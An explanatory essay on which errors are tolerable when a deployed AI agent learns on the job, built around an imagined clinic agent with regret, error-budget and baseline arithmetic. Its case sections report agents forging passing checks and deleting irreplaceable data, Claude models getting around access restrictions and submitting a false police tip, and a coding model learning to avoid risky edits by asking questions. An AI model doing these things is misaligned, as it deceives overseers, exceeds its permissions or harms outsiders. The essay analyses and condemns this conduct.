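# Which errors are acceptable when an AI system learns on the job around people

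## How AI systems learn after deployment, and why learning produces errors

Developers train and test most AI systems, then release them with their weights fixed (the weights are the billions of numbers that determine a model's output for a given input). Until a new version comes out, the system handles its thousandth case the same way as its first. Some systems now keep learning after release. *Learning on the job* means any lasting change in a deployed system's behaviour that comes from its own work, whether the system stores the change in its weights, in a memory it reads before a task, or in its written instructions. A system can learn things on the job that no training set contains, such as which of a clinic's doctors always runs late. It learns some of these things by making mistakes, and where it works around people, those mistakes affect them.

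*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test for such systems, writes the idea as an update rule. Before its n-th update a system has weights θₙ and a stored state sₙ, meaning everything it retains outside the weights. The update Uₙ combines both with new experience eₙ:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

If the weights stay frozen, only s changes. Information that disappears when a conversation ends is not part of the weights or s, so an assistant that picks up a patient's nickname and loses it when the chat closes has not learned on the job.

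An imaginary clinic uses an agent (a language model that can act through software as well as write text) to handle about 200 patient messages a day. The agent books an appointment, answers the question, or passes the message to a nurse. It learns when a nurse moves a booking or rewrites an answer, because it receives the corrected version and can act differently next time. The mildest error it can make is booking the wrong slot, which someone can fix with a phone call. A far more serious one is overlooking a possible emergency, as when a patient mentions chest pain in the third line of a message about a repeat prescription and the agent deals only with the prescription.

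### Four forms of learning on the job

The forms differ in how soon a lesson takes effect and in what it takes to remove one.

| What changes | When the lesson takes effect | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | At the next task | Edit or delete the note |
| Instructions and skills | At the next task, sometimes during the current one | Restore the earlier text |
| Weights, in batches | With the next version, often months later | Return to the old version and lose the rest of the batch too |
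| Weights, continually | Within hours | Return to an earlier copy and lose everything learned since |

Language-model agents mostly store what they learn as text. According to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), retraining a large model after every session costs far too much, and training it on a few recent interactions erodes its general abilities. Developers therefore leave the model's weights unchanged and let the agent change its *harness*, which is everything around the model, including its standing instructions, memory and skill library.

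The simplest way for an AI system to learn after deployment is to keep notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder they could write in. After roughly ten thousand steps, an older model, Sonnet 3.7, had written 413 files, one for every battle, item and character it met, and had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. A newer model, Fable 5, had ten files and four badges. It kept plans and rules it had tested, and left out anything the screen would show anyway. Anthropic also offers a process called dreaming, in which a model rereads past work between sessions and reorganises the memory. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the customer can let dreaming update the memory automatically or review the changes first. Changes are easy to undo because the process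 builds a new memory and leaves the original intact, as The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports.

The published system most similar to the clinic agent handles customer requests for a bank. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen models 97 simulated requests, four times each, and about 700 policy documents to search. The agent could write to its memory only after a conversation had ended and the feedback had arrived, which keeps it from storing answers it was confident in but got wrong. Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with memory as without it when told only whether it was right or wrong, and 2.6 times as often when also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure. On the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised success from 24.8% to 39.7%. A clinic should probably expect smaller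 gains, because the requests were repeated, the feedback was never wrong, and all three authors work for the company that makes the memory system.

Other evidence on memory is less encouraging. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often read too much into what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned. Keeping earlier work in the model's context worked better than the dedicated memory systems. Anthropic's later tests on the same benchmark suggest that part of the problem lay in the models. Sonnet 4.6 recorded guesses about why an answer had failed but left them untested. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to test its guesses consistently and store the confirmed rule.

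An agent can also rewrite its own skills, which are stored procedures for particular kinds of task. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PILOT in the Loop*, run two copies of one frozen model. One copy does the work, and the other supervises it and can redirect or stop it during a run. The supervisor also writes procedures and known pitfalls into a skill library and a memory, which every later worker loads. Over 20 further rounds of the same 89 command-line tasks, the best pass rate rose from 66.3% to 80.9% with the model GLM-5.1 and from 68.5% to 80.9% with Kimi-K2.6. The models also generated over 40% less text per task.

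Those results come from the best rounds, not the last ones, and the system had met every task before, so the gains reflect practice more than transfer to new work. The mid-run redirection seems to matter less than the design suggests. In a separate test with fresh libraries, it visibly helped in 2.3% of GLM-5.1's successful runs and 10.6% of Kimi-K2.6's. PILOT also had an advantage over a clinic, where no automatic test can establish that a patient got the right advice. Each of PILOT's tasks came with an automatic test, and only skills from runs that passed went into the next round's library.

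Robots mostly learn in the third way. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which developers log what happened in deployment, including failures and human takeovers, collect more data where they find gaps, update the weights offline, and release the result only if it passes validation. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its model π*0.6 first on human demonstrations, then on corrections by people, and then on the robot's own attempts. Amin and colleagues (2026) report that it folded laundry in real homes for hours, assembled boxes in a factory and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

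The robots that customers use get these gains when a new version of the model is released. In a statement that Physical Intelligence publishes, a firm that uses the company's models to pack online orders describes an improvement with each generation, from π0 to π0.5 to π0.6. Between releases, the robots do not learn from their own mistakes. The weights of the language models above, Claude, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, also change only when their developers release new versions. In the meantime, an agent built on one of these models learns only if its harness stores something.

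Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, comes closest to continual learning in the weights. It retrains its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live use, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs its test suites and releases the new copy if the tests show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. In comparisons on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These figures describe an older model, as Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reviews. Composer still learns only between versions, but each version lasts hours. The research system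 in *CLaaS* (2026) follows the same pattern for any agent that works through a chat interface, storing live runs and training on them in the background.

Whether notes or weight updates suit a job better depends partly on what the system has to learn. Lorica (2026) argues in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that notes are easier to inspect, correct and roll back, while weight updates may build more general skills. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning during use adapted best when facts changed but was sensitive to noisy rewards, and a clinic's feedback is noisy. The two can also work together. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), reinforcement learning refined how agents used the experience they had retained. For the clinic agent, notes look like the sensible start because a nurse can read them, although deleting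 a bad note does not undo harm it has already caused, such as a missed appointment.

### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Suppose 40 of the clinic's 200 daily messages ask to move an appointment, and the agent can respond in two ways. It can offer the first free slot, which thousands of past messages show works 80% of the time. Or it can first ask which days suit the patient. Asking would work 90% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. The agent has tried it five times and, by bad luck, it worked only three times, so its observed success rate is 60%.

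*Exploitation* means taking the option with the best record so far. *Exploration* means trying an option whose result is uncertain in order to learn from it. An agent that only exploits compares 80% for offering the first free slot with 60% for asking, and keeps offering the slot. Each new message improves its estimate for that option, but its estimate for asking stays at 60% because it never asks again. A good option can get a low estimate without extraordinary bad luck. One that works nine times in ten will succeed three times or fewer in five tries about 8% of the time.

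*Regret* measures what the agent loses. It is the total shortfall between what a learner achieved and what a reference policy would have achieved on the same cases. If the reference always picks the better option, the expected regret after T messages is

R(T) = Σ (μ* − μₐ₍ₜ₎), summed over t = 1, …, T

where μ* is the success rate of the better option and μₐ₍ₜ₎ that of the option the agent chose for message t. Here each message adds 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. That makes four avoidable failures a day and 1,000 in a working year of 250 days, and the total keeps rising in a straight line for as long as the agent avoids asking. Zero regret would still not mean zero errors, since the better option fails on one message in ten.

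Suppose the agent tries asking on 100 messages, of which the old method would have failed on about 20. If asking works 90% of the time, about 10 will go badly, and the result will almost certainly be clear enough to justify a switch. If asking works only 60% of the time, as the record suggests, about 40 will go badly, and patients will bear the 20 extra failures. The agent cannot know beforehand which will happen. On these numbers, the trial is still worth running even if there is only a one in ten chance that asking is better, because it would cause an expected 0.9 × 20 = 18 extra failures and prevent an expected 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 over the year.

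The sum comes out that way because a failure means only one more message about a slot. If the two options were instead an established and an untested way of spotting chest pain, with the same percentages, the 20 extra failures would be 20 missed reports. The formula would still count each of them as one, the same as a misplaced booking. Some learning methods confine the trials to cases where failure does little harm, but the learner still has to try the untested option in some cases or get the information from someone who has.

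Real agents do get stuck on the option they know. In one run that Xiao and colleagues describe, the worker had to write a program to beat five others in a programming contest. It spent over twenty minutes tuning variants of one design that kept producing draws. The second copy of the model then told it to drop the design and start from a published program, and the resulting program met all five required win rates.

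Rules about what an agent may write to memory can create the same problem. When Tablan and colleagues' agent was told only that it had failed, it was allowed to record what to avoid but not what to do instead. This is a reasonable precaution when the feedback is always right. In the clinic, however, a patient may reject a good slot because a child has fallen ill, and a note to avoid that kind of slot would keep the agent from offering it long after that one rejection.

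### Exploration, lack of skill and wrong lessons

Suppose the clinic agent puts a patient in the wrong slot. It may have made an *exploratory error*, a mistake that happens because the system tried something it did not yet know to be right, such as a new way of choosing slots. It may have lacked skill and misread "Friday week" while doing its usual work. Or it may have learned a wrong rule. For example, a nurse may have moved two Friday bookings in March because a doctor was on leave, and the agent noted that this doctor does not work on Fridays. This last kind of error recurs every week until someone finds the note.

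Experience makes up for a lack of skill less than one might hope. Without memory, Mistral Large failed 84 of the 97 banking requests on all four tries. When Tablan and colleagues gave it the verified answer after each failure, it solved 22 of those 84 at least once but never solved the other 62. Sometimes a system has stored the right lesson but does not retrieve it, which to a patient or a nurse looks like ignoring corrections. Lorica cites an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries before each one, so it retrieved the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule was available.

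Learning adds errors of its own when a system records a wrong lesson, and one of the Pokémon runs shows how such errors spread. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's experiments, describes a false note that placed a building on the east side of a mountain when it stood on the west. Claude used the building as a landmark, recorded the mountain as crossed, and walked off a one-way ledge that led back to the start. It then explained the fall in a way that fitted the note, concluding that it had gone too far west. It fell three times, retreated to an earlier town, and never reached the next city. When Anthropic ran the dreaming process on the same folder, Claude compared the notes with the record of play, corrected the location, and got through.

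A lesson can also be right when the agent learns it and become wrong later. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a study in which the facts changed after the agent had learned them. An agent that only added notes then scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. When a wrong lesson is stored in a model's weights, there is no line of text to find. For example, Composer for a time learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, and Cursor noticed only because it was monitoring how often the model edited code.

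Operators need to tell these errors apart because the remedies differ. If the error was exploratory, the operator has to decide where the agent may experiment. If the agent lacked the skill, it needs better training, or such cases should go to a person. If it learned a wrong lesson, the operator has to correct the lesson and review everything the agent did under it. Lorica recommends comparing a learning agent with an identical copy whose memory is wiped between tasks, to measure whether it learns at all. The same comparison can help diagnose a single error. The operator can rerun the message several times with the memory empty. If the agent now gets it right, a stored lesson is the likely cause, and if it fails again, it never had the skill. For lessons stored in the weights, the previous version of the agent can serve as the wiped copy. These comparisons can't identify an exploratory error,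 so the agent has to log that it is experimenting when it acts.

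## Sorting errors into tolerable and intolerable

An operator who knows why an error happened knows how to repair it, but not whether it was acceptable. A clinic can tolerate a few bookings in the wrong week but not a few missed heart attacks, even if the same careless reading caused both.

### Six questions about an error

An operator can start by asking whether an error is reversible. An *irreversible error* is one whose harm nobody can undo or make good later. A clinic can correct a wrong booking until the time of the appointment, and can usually make up for it afterward with a new one. An email that gives one patient's test results to another becomes irreversible as soon as the wrong person reads it.

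The severity of a harm is separate from whether it can be reversed. A patient who is given the wrong day for an appointment irreversibly loses a morning, yet few clinics would withdraw an agent over that. Deleting the whole appointment diary is reversible if there is a backup, but restoring it might take a day, during which forty patients arrive whom the staff aren't expecting.

Whether someone will notice in time depends on the clinic as much as on the error. People can still prevent lasting harm if

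time to notice + time to repair < time until the harm becomes permanent

A nurse who checks the agent's work every evening can correct a mistake in a booking made on Monday for Friday, but would find out far too late that the agent had overlooked a patient's mention of chest pain at ten in the morning. Overlooking it would be much less dangerous if a nurse looked at every message within five minutes.

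The agent can also learn something useful from some errors. The trial of asking patients which days suit them risked about 20 extra failures for a chance of preventing 1,000 a year. But the agent learns nothing new from booking a patient with a doctor on leave if its instructions already included the leave calendar, or from repeating an error that a nurse corrected last week.

The agent may not need to practise on live patients, even when the lesson is valuable. The clinic can give it old messages whose outcomes are known, or let it draft replies that nobody sends, much as surgical trainees make their first mistakes on simulators. The clinic can use old messages to test whether the agent spots chest pain, but not whether patients like being asked about days, because nobody asked them at the time. So the clinic has a reason to experiment live with bookings, and much less reason with emergencies.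 Old messages will not contain every way of describing a heart attack, but the agent can encounter new ones by reading live messages alongside a nurse who makes the decision.

The remaining question is whether the agent broke a rule or hid what it did. Suppose it books a slot and writes "patient confirmed" in the log, although the patient never replied. The slot happens to suit the patient, so nobody is harmed. But the nurse who finds the entry now has to doubt every other "patient confirmed" in the log. A useful lesson can outweigh a few misplaced bookings, but it is not obvious that it could ever outweigh this loss of trust. Surgeons have long treated rule-breaking and concealment differently from ordinary mistakes.

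### How surgeons judge trainees

In *Forgive and Remember* (1979), the sociologist Charles Bosk described how senior surgeons judge the mistakes of residents, new doctors who spend years training in a specialty under supervision in a hospital. He spent 18 months in the surgical residency at the University of Chicago, according to a surgeon's essay for the Association for Academic Surgery. The attendings, the senior surgeons responsible for patients, distinguished four kinds of error.

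In a *technical error*, a resident works conscientiously but lacks the skill. An essay in Creative Nonfiction gives the example of a surgeon who ties off a blood vessel that should have stayed open. In a *judgmental error*, the surgeon chooses the wrong course, such as operating at the wrong time. A *normative error* breaches the duties of the role. For example, a resident doesn't tell the attending that a patient got worse overnight, despite knowing it, or claims to have checked a result without looking. A *quasi-normative error* breaks one attending's personal rule, such as when a resident closes the skin with staples although that attending insists on stitches.

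Bosk found that attendings forgave technical and judgmental errors if the resident reported them promptly, helped correct them and did not keep making them. The attendings also remembered these errors, because a repeated slip began to look like a failure to try, which is a normative error. They forgave breaches of duty far less readily, even when the patient came to no harm.

Attendings tolerated clumsiness more than dishonesty partly because they saw each patient briefly and depended on residents for the rest. They could step in if a clumsy resident reported accurately, but if a resident concealed a problem, they lost that chance and had to wonder about every earlier report. They also expected practice to improve a resident's technique, whereas they saw dishonesty as a sign of character that more operations would not change. In *Thinking Aloud*, an essay on the COVID-19 pandemic, the surgeon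 Dinerstein applies the same ranking to public life and is most concerned about normative errors, in which people put themselves ahead of those they serve.

This ranking describes how a profession kept order among its members, which doesn't show that it served patients well. *Education of a Knife*, a review in The Nation, cites the sociologist's finding that doctors have largely policed themselves and decided which transgressions matter. In *Learning compassion*, the surgeon Larry Zaroff recalls injuring a patient through a technical error and writing to other heart surgeons to ask how they lived with theirs. Colleagues can forgive such an error, but the patient has to live with the injury even if the mistake was honest.

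Many hospitals now use a scheme known as *just culture*, which the engineer and lawyer David Marx did much to develop. It sorts behaviour by the choice a person made. *Human error* is an unintended slip, such as picking up the wrong one of two similar vials. Managers should console the person and change how the vials are stored. *At-risk behaviour* is a shortcut whose danger the person no longer sees or wrongly thinks justified. For example, a nurse might skip the barcode scan because the scanner is slow and nothing has gone wrong before. Managers should coach the nurse and provide a faster scanner. *Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk, and warrants discipline.

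The two schemes agree about honest slips, but just culture explains shortcuts better. The nurse who skips the scan has breached a duty under the surgeons' scheme. Under Marx's, the nurse has drifted into a habit that the workplace rewarded, and punishing one nurse would leave the reward in place. Just culture is less useful for breaches that carry hardly any risk, such as the false "patient confirmed", which the surgeons would take seriously at once.

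### What changes when the trainee is an AI system

Both schemes depend partly on what a person intended or knew. With a language model, an operator can often rely on its instructions and logs instead. If the agent took an action it had been told not to take, or reported a check that does not appear in its log, the operator can treat the error as normative without determining what the model intended.

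Shortcuts deserve particular attention in a system that learns on the job, because learning can produce them. Each time the clinic agent skips confirming a patient's date of birth, it finishes sooner and usually nothing goes wrong. If its feedback covers only speed and complaints, it will learn that skipping works, and coaching it will mean changing that feedback.

A common test in safety work, recommended by the psychologist James Reason, is to ask whether another competent person in the same position might have done the same. If so, the fault probably lies in the situation, and the individual deserves little blame. An operator can run this test on an AI system almost literally, by giving the same case to several copies. But if every copy fails, that doesn't justify leaving the system in place, since the same error will occur wherever the clinic or anyone else uses it.

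Quasi-normative errors become a problem when the agent remembers the wrong lesson from them. One nurse may like long replies and another short ones. An agent that annoys a nurse while finding this out has done little harm, but it should not store that nurse's preference as a rule for the whole clinic.

### Harm inside successful runs

Operators will misclassify errors if they look only at whether the task succeeded. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs step by step. The agent worked in a computer terminal in 1,851 runs, repaired software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third resolved their disagreements. Language models then classified the mistakes and searched all the runs, including the successful ones, for unsafe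 actions.

About 1,122 runs contained an identifiable first mistake. Of these, 343 (30.5%) still solved the task, a figure the researchers call directional because it rests on a smaller sample than their main results. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Agents recovered from about three quarters of their first mistakes in software repair, where failing tests expose errors, but from fewer than one in five in the terminal. Within each setting, recovery rates differed by at most two percentage points between agents that had noticed their mistake and those that hadn't. A clinic has few automatic tests of whether a patient got the right advice, so recovery there is probably closer to the terminal rate.

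The safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions. All 65 were unnecessary for the task, the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of them, and 75% were irreversible. These are percentages of the flagged actions, which occurred in at most 65 runs, or 2.6% of the total. Depending on which of the two judge models assessed them, between 3 and 14 of the runs that counted as solved included an irreversible, destructive action. All 65 flagged actions may have been unnecessary partly because a judge would rarely call a deletion unsafe if the task required it.

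In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. The run still counted as solved. The agent executed exactly the command it had chosen, so the error was not a slip. It is closest to at-risk behaviour, because the agent took a convenient shortcut without considering the danger. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check, which are clearly normative errors.

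Most of the agents ran on 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and newer models may do such things less often. The study also did not test learning on the job, but a system that learns could repeat such errors. PILOT keeps skills only from runs that passed their tests. The run that deleted the experiment passed its tests, so a learner with PILOT's filter could store "clear the largest directory when the disk is full" as a proven method.

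Six leading models tried to find the first mistake in each failed software and terminal run, and even the best located it exactly in fewer than a third of the runs. Rahman and colleagues did much better with Scout, a small model they trained on the annotated runs. When Scout chose among several attempts at the same terminal task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt.

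### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took during tests and the company's own work. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used outside services to evade limits in their own web tool. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the disclosure gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs that contained one. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out how often this happens.

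Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in the sensitive form, which was on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, and indicated that it might have information about one of the cases. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and was not forwarded to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them more than eleven weeks later.

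The error had trivial results, since the police can delete the tip and no detective spent time on it. The answers to the other questions are worse. Nobody noticed the error in time, and only the spam marking kept the tip from investigators. A copy of the police form on a closed test site would have shown the same behaviour, so learning from it did not require the real form. The most serious problem is that the tip was false. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, describes the model as posing as a person who might have information. In the surgeons' terms this was a normative error, and an operator should not accept even one such tip for the sake of learning.

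Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. When Claude could see that it faced a restriction, getting around it was a breach of duty, however useful the data behind it. A medical resident who broke into a drug cabinet because the person with the key was at lunch would breach their duty in the same way. Claude's use of an outside service to stretch the limits of its own web tool seems milder, and closer to at-risk behaviour. It still matters, because operators rely on those limits when they decide how much supervision an agent needs.

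Anthropic considers all this much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Even in those incidents, Anthropic found that the models kept to the exercises they had been given and never tried to hide evidence of what they did. That makes the breaches less serious, because a supervisor can read the record to find a breach and stop the next one, but not if the agent has tampered with the record.

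The people who set up the task should be judged too. If they let a model act on random live pages without thinking about what forms it might meet, that would count as at-risk behaviour under just culture. If they foresaw false submissions and went ahead anyway, it would be closer to recklessness. Rijo reports that Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, so the company should now be able to learn about these faults without false submissions reaching outsiders such as the police.

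### Harm, conduct and wrongs that no lesson justifies

Suppose the clinic agent is testing whether patients reply sooner to a message from a named nurse. It signs 100 booking messages with the name of a nurse who never saw them. Patients reply sooner, and nobody is harmed.

Someone who judges by expected harm would multiply each possible harm by its probability, add up the results, and compare the total with the value of the lesson. By that standard, the trial may well be acceptable. This approach has the advantages that it can be used to set a limit on risk and that it counts an injury the same whether or not the agent followed the rules, which is probably how the injured patient sees it. But it needs probabilities, and there may be no good estimates for behaviour that nobody has tried. It would also permit almost any deception if the lesson were valuable enough.

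Judging errors by conduct, as the Chicago surgeons did, means asking whether the agent took due care and reported honestly. The false signatures fail that test. An operator can assess conduct before anyone gets hurt, and conduct gives some indication of how the agent behaves unobserved. But conduct alone is not a strict enough standard. A careful and scrupulously honest agent could still miss an emergency every week, and the clinic would have to take it off that work.

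Others hold that some wrongs are impermissible no matter how much the system learns from them. Many of them follow Immanuel Kant in thinking that nobody may use a person merely as a means, and the patients who received the false signatures had no chance to refuse their part in the experiment (consent is covered below). Critics reply that a rule without exceptions will sometimes forbid the action that would have helped most. An absolute rule against risking a death would also be unworkable, because any reply to a patient carries some tiny chance of contributing to one, so the agent could never reply. Absolute rules therefore have to name acts that the agent can recognise and avoid, such as signing as someone else or altering a log.

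The expected-harm view itself provides a good argument for giving a learning system a few absolute rules. The operator estimates probabilities from logs, incident reports and the agent's own account of what it did. If the agent may falsify these whenever the calculation favours it, the operator can no longer do the calculation. So it makes sense to check first whether an error involves deception or a forbidden act, and to weigh harm against learning only for the errors that remain. The list of forbidden acts should be short, because an agent with hundreds of absolute rules would have trouble doing any work.

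Luck complicates all of these judgments. Suppose two copies of the agent overlook the same sentence about chest pain, and one patient has a strained muscle while the other has a heart attack. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, after essays by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. If the clinic forgives one copy and withdraws the other, it is responding to a difference between the patients, since both copies made the same error.

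It makes sense to judge a decision on the information available when the agent made it. The annotators in the hidden-failures study did this, counting a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence at that point. A near miss is then classified the same way as a disaster with the same cause, and the false police tip is just as serious an error even though it landed in a spam folder. Outcomes still matter for deciding what the injured person is owed. They are also evidence about the agent's decisions when there are enough of them, since thirty bad results of the same kind are probably not due to chance.

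This standard would excuse an agent that acted reasonably on what it knew but didn't check for more information. The agent that cleared the directory had no evidence that the experiment was irreplaceable, but it had not checked. Of the actions that Rahman and colleagues flagged as unsafe, 54% were marked correct by the step labels. The standard should therefore also consider what the agent could easily have found out, and require more checking when an action is hard to undo.

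### Excess caution is also an error

An operator who punishes every mistake will get an agent that declines to act. *Abstention*, which means leaving a case to a safe default or a person, keeps the agent's own record clean, but somebody else has to do the work. If the clinic agent passes all 200 daily messages to one nurse, and each takes three minutes, the nurse needs ten hours. A message about chest pain may then sit for hours behind requests to move an appointment. If the agent passes on only the 30 most worrying messages, the nurse can read them all in an hour and a half.

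The agent should refer a message when the expected harm of handling it alone exceeds the cost of referring it. With p the probability that the message conceals an emergency the agent would miss, M the harm of missing one, and c the cost of a referral, it should refer when

p × M > c, or equivalently p > c / M

If missing an emergency is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an emergency, which is already very cautious. But the harm of an unnecessary referral, c, is not fixed. Once the nurse has a backlog, each further referral delays other patients, some of them seriously ill, so the threshold should rise. It should fall again if more nursing time becomes available.

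Systems that check other systems can be too cautious in the same way. When Rahman and colleagues asked models to say which software runs had failed, about two in five of the runs GPT-5.5 flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 instead missed about two thirds of the real failures. A nurse who gets too many false alarms will start reading the flagged messages less carefully, so over-caution eventually causes some missed emergencies.

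The patients harmed by needless referrals are hard to see. A patient who receives wrong advice may complain, while one who waited three hours for a simple answer is more likely to blame the clinic than the agent. If nurses correct bad replies but never object to needless referrals, the agent will learn to refer more, much as Cursor's coding model learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. The clinic should log each needless referral as an error and tell the agent about it.

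### Sorting the clinic agent's errors

In the table, "allowed" means the clinic accepts some errors of this kind, up to a limit it sets in advance. "Only under supervision" means the agent may attempt the task if a nurse checks the result in time to prevent harm. "Never allowed" means the clinic accepts no errors of this kind, even while the agent is learning, and suspends the agent from the task after a single one.

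| Error | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a slot that does not suit the patient | Allowed | A phone call fixes it, and the agent learns from the correction |
| Asks which days suit when the patient wanted the first free slot | Allowed | The harm is slight, and only live patients can show which method works better |
| Writes a reply that is longer than a nurse would like | Allowed | It breaks one person's preference and harms nobody |
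| Refers a routine message to a nurse | Allowed | One referral costs minutes, though many of them delay urgent cases |
| Drafts wrong advice about a medicine | Only under supervision | The harm can be serious, but a nurse can correct the draft before it goes out |
| Marks a possible emergency as routine | Only under supervision | The harm may be irreversible, so a nurse has to read the message promptly as well |
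| Turns one nurse's correction into a rule for the whole clinic | Only under supervision | A wrong rule would repeat the error until someone found it |
| Tries a new way of spotting emergencies while nobody else reads the messages | Never allowed | Patients could die for a lesson that the agent can learn beside a nurse |
| Opens records that it has no permission to see | Never allowed | It breaks a rule on which the clinic's supervision depends |
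| Signs a message as a nurse who has not seen it | Never allowed | It deceives the patient, whatever the agent learns |
| Logs a check that it did not make, or deletes the record of an error | Never allowed | The clinic can no longer tell which other errors have occurred |

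## Setting limits on how often errors may happen

Deciding to allow a kind of error also requires deciding how many to allow. An *error budget* is a limit, set in advance, on how many errors of a given kind may occur in a given period. The term comes from software operations. Google's *Introduction* to the way it runs its services defines the budget as one minus the reliability target, so a service that should be available 99.99% of the time may be down for 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Once a service has used up its budget, Google can stop new releases for the rest of the quarter.

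This works for downtime because one minute of it is much like another. Errors in a clinic vary far more, and the limits for reversible and irreversible ones have to be calculated differently.

### Errors that add up and errors that must not happen

At 200 messages a day, the clinic agent handles 50,000 in a working year. Suppose it uses 5% of them, ten a day, for exploration. Assume that all ten are routine messages, that the usual method fails on 20% of such messages, and that untested methods fail on 40% on average. Exploration then costs

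10 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 2 extra errors a day

or 500 a year. If a nurse needs five minutes to repair each one, that is ten minutes of work a day. Later gains can offset it. If the agent's discoveries cut the failure rate on the other 190 messages by just over one percentage point, they prevent two errors a day and the exploration has paid for itself.

A missed heart attack in March does not become less serious because the agent does better in June. For irreversible errors, the operator needs to know the chance that none will happen at all. If each message carries a probability p of such an error, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through n messages without one is

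P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

| Irreversible errors per message | Expected in a year | Chance of none in a year | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

An agent that avoids irreversible harm on 99.99% of messages is almost certain to cause some within a year. To have a 95% chance of causing none in that time, it must limit such harm to about one message in a million.

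That is less hopeless than it sounds, because most messages cannot conceal an emergency. If 500 of the 50,000 do, the agent may miss about one in 10,000 of those 500-a-year cases and still meet the standard. A second reader helps too. If the agent misses five emergencies a year and a nurse catches 99% of what it misses in time, the expected number falls to 0.05. But the two rates multiply only if the nurse's lapses have nothing to do with the agent's. A vaguely worded message may mislead both, and a nurse who has watched the agent get things right for months may start to skim. (How many reviewed cases it takes to prove such a low rate is covered below.)

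The same arithmetic supports the ban on trying new ways of spotting emergencies while nobody else reads the messages. If the agent tried a new method on 5% of its messages, or 2,500 a year, and the method missed an emergency once in every 1,000 messages, the clinic should expect 2.5 missed emergencies a year and would have only an 8% chance of none.

### Which baseline to compare with

Five missed emergencies a year may be acceptable if the clinic was missing more than that before it used the agent. The *baseline* is the performance of whoever or whatever would do the work if the learner did not. Operators can choose the baseline in several ways, and their choice can change whether the agent is acceptable, as these invented figures show.

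| Baseline | Emergencies missed in a year | Verdict on an agent that misses five |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's present nurses | 8 | Better, by three |
| The best available triage nurse | 2 | Worse, by three |
| No service, so patients have nobody to write to | 30 | Better, by 25 |

When an agent would take over the present staff's work, it makes sense to base the limit on their error rate, since they would otherwise be caring for the patients. But this sets a low standard for a bad clinic, so one with exhausted nurses could install an agent that a clinic with rested nurses would have to reject.

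Comparing the agent with the best available professional avoids this problem. The comparison makes sense for irreversible errors if the clinic could actually hire that person or forward the difficult messages to them. If it could not, requiring the agent to meet that standard leaves patients with eight missed emergencies instead of five.

"No service" is a fair baseline for messages that arrive at two in the morning, when nobody would otherwise read them. Sellers will prefer this baseline because almost anything beats it, and a clinic could create the conditions for it by dismissing its nurses. The operator should set the baseline before deployment and should not base it on a staff shortage that it created.

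The copy that does not learn is another baseline. Suppose it would miss five emergencies a year and the learning agent misses six. Both miss fewer than the nurses do now, but learning has led to one more missed emergency. Doing better than the nurses may justify using the agent, but it doesn't justify letting the agent experiment.

### Staying close to the baseline while learning

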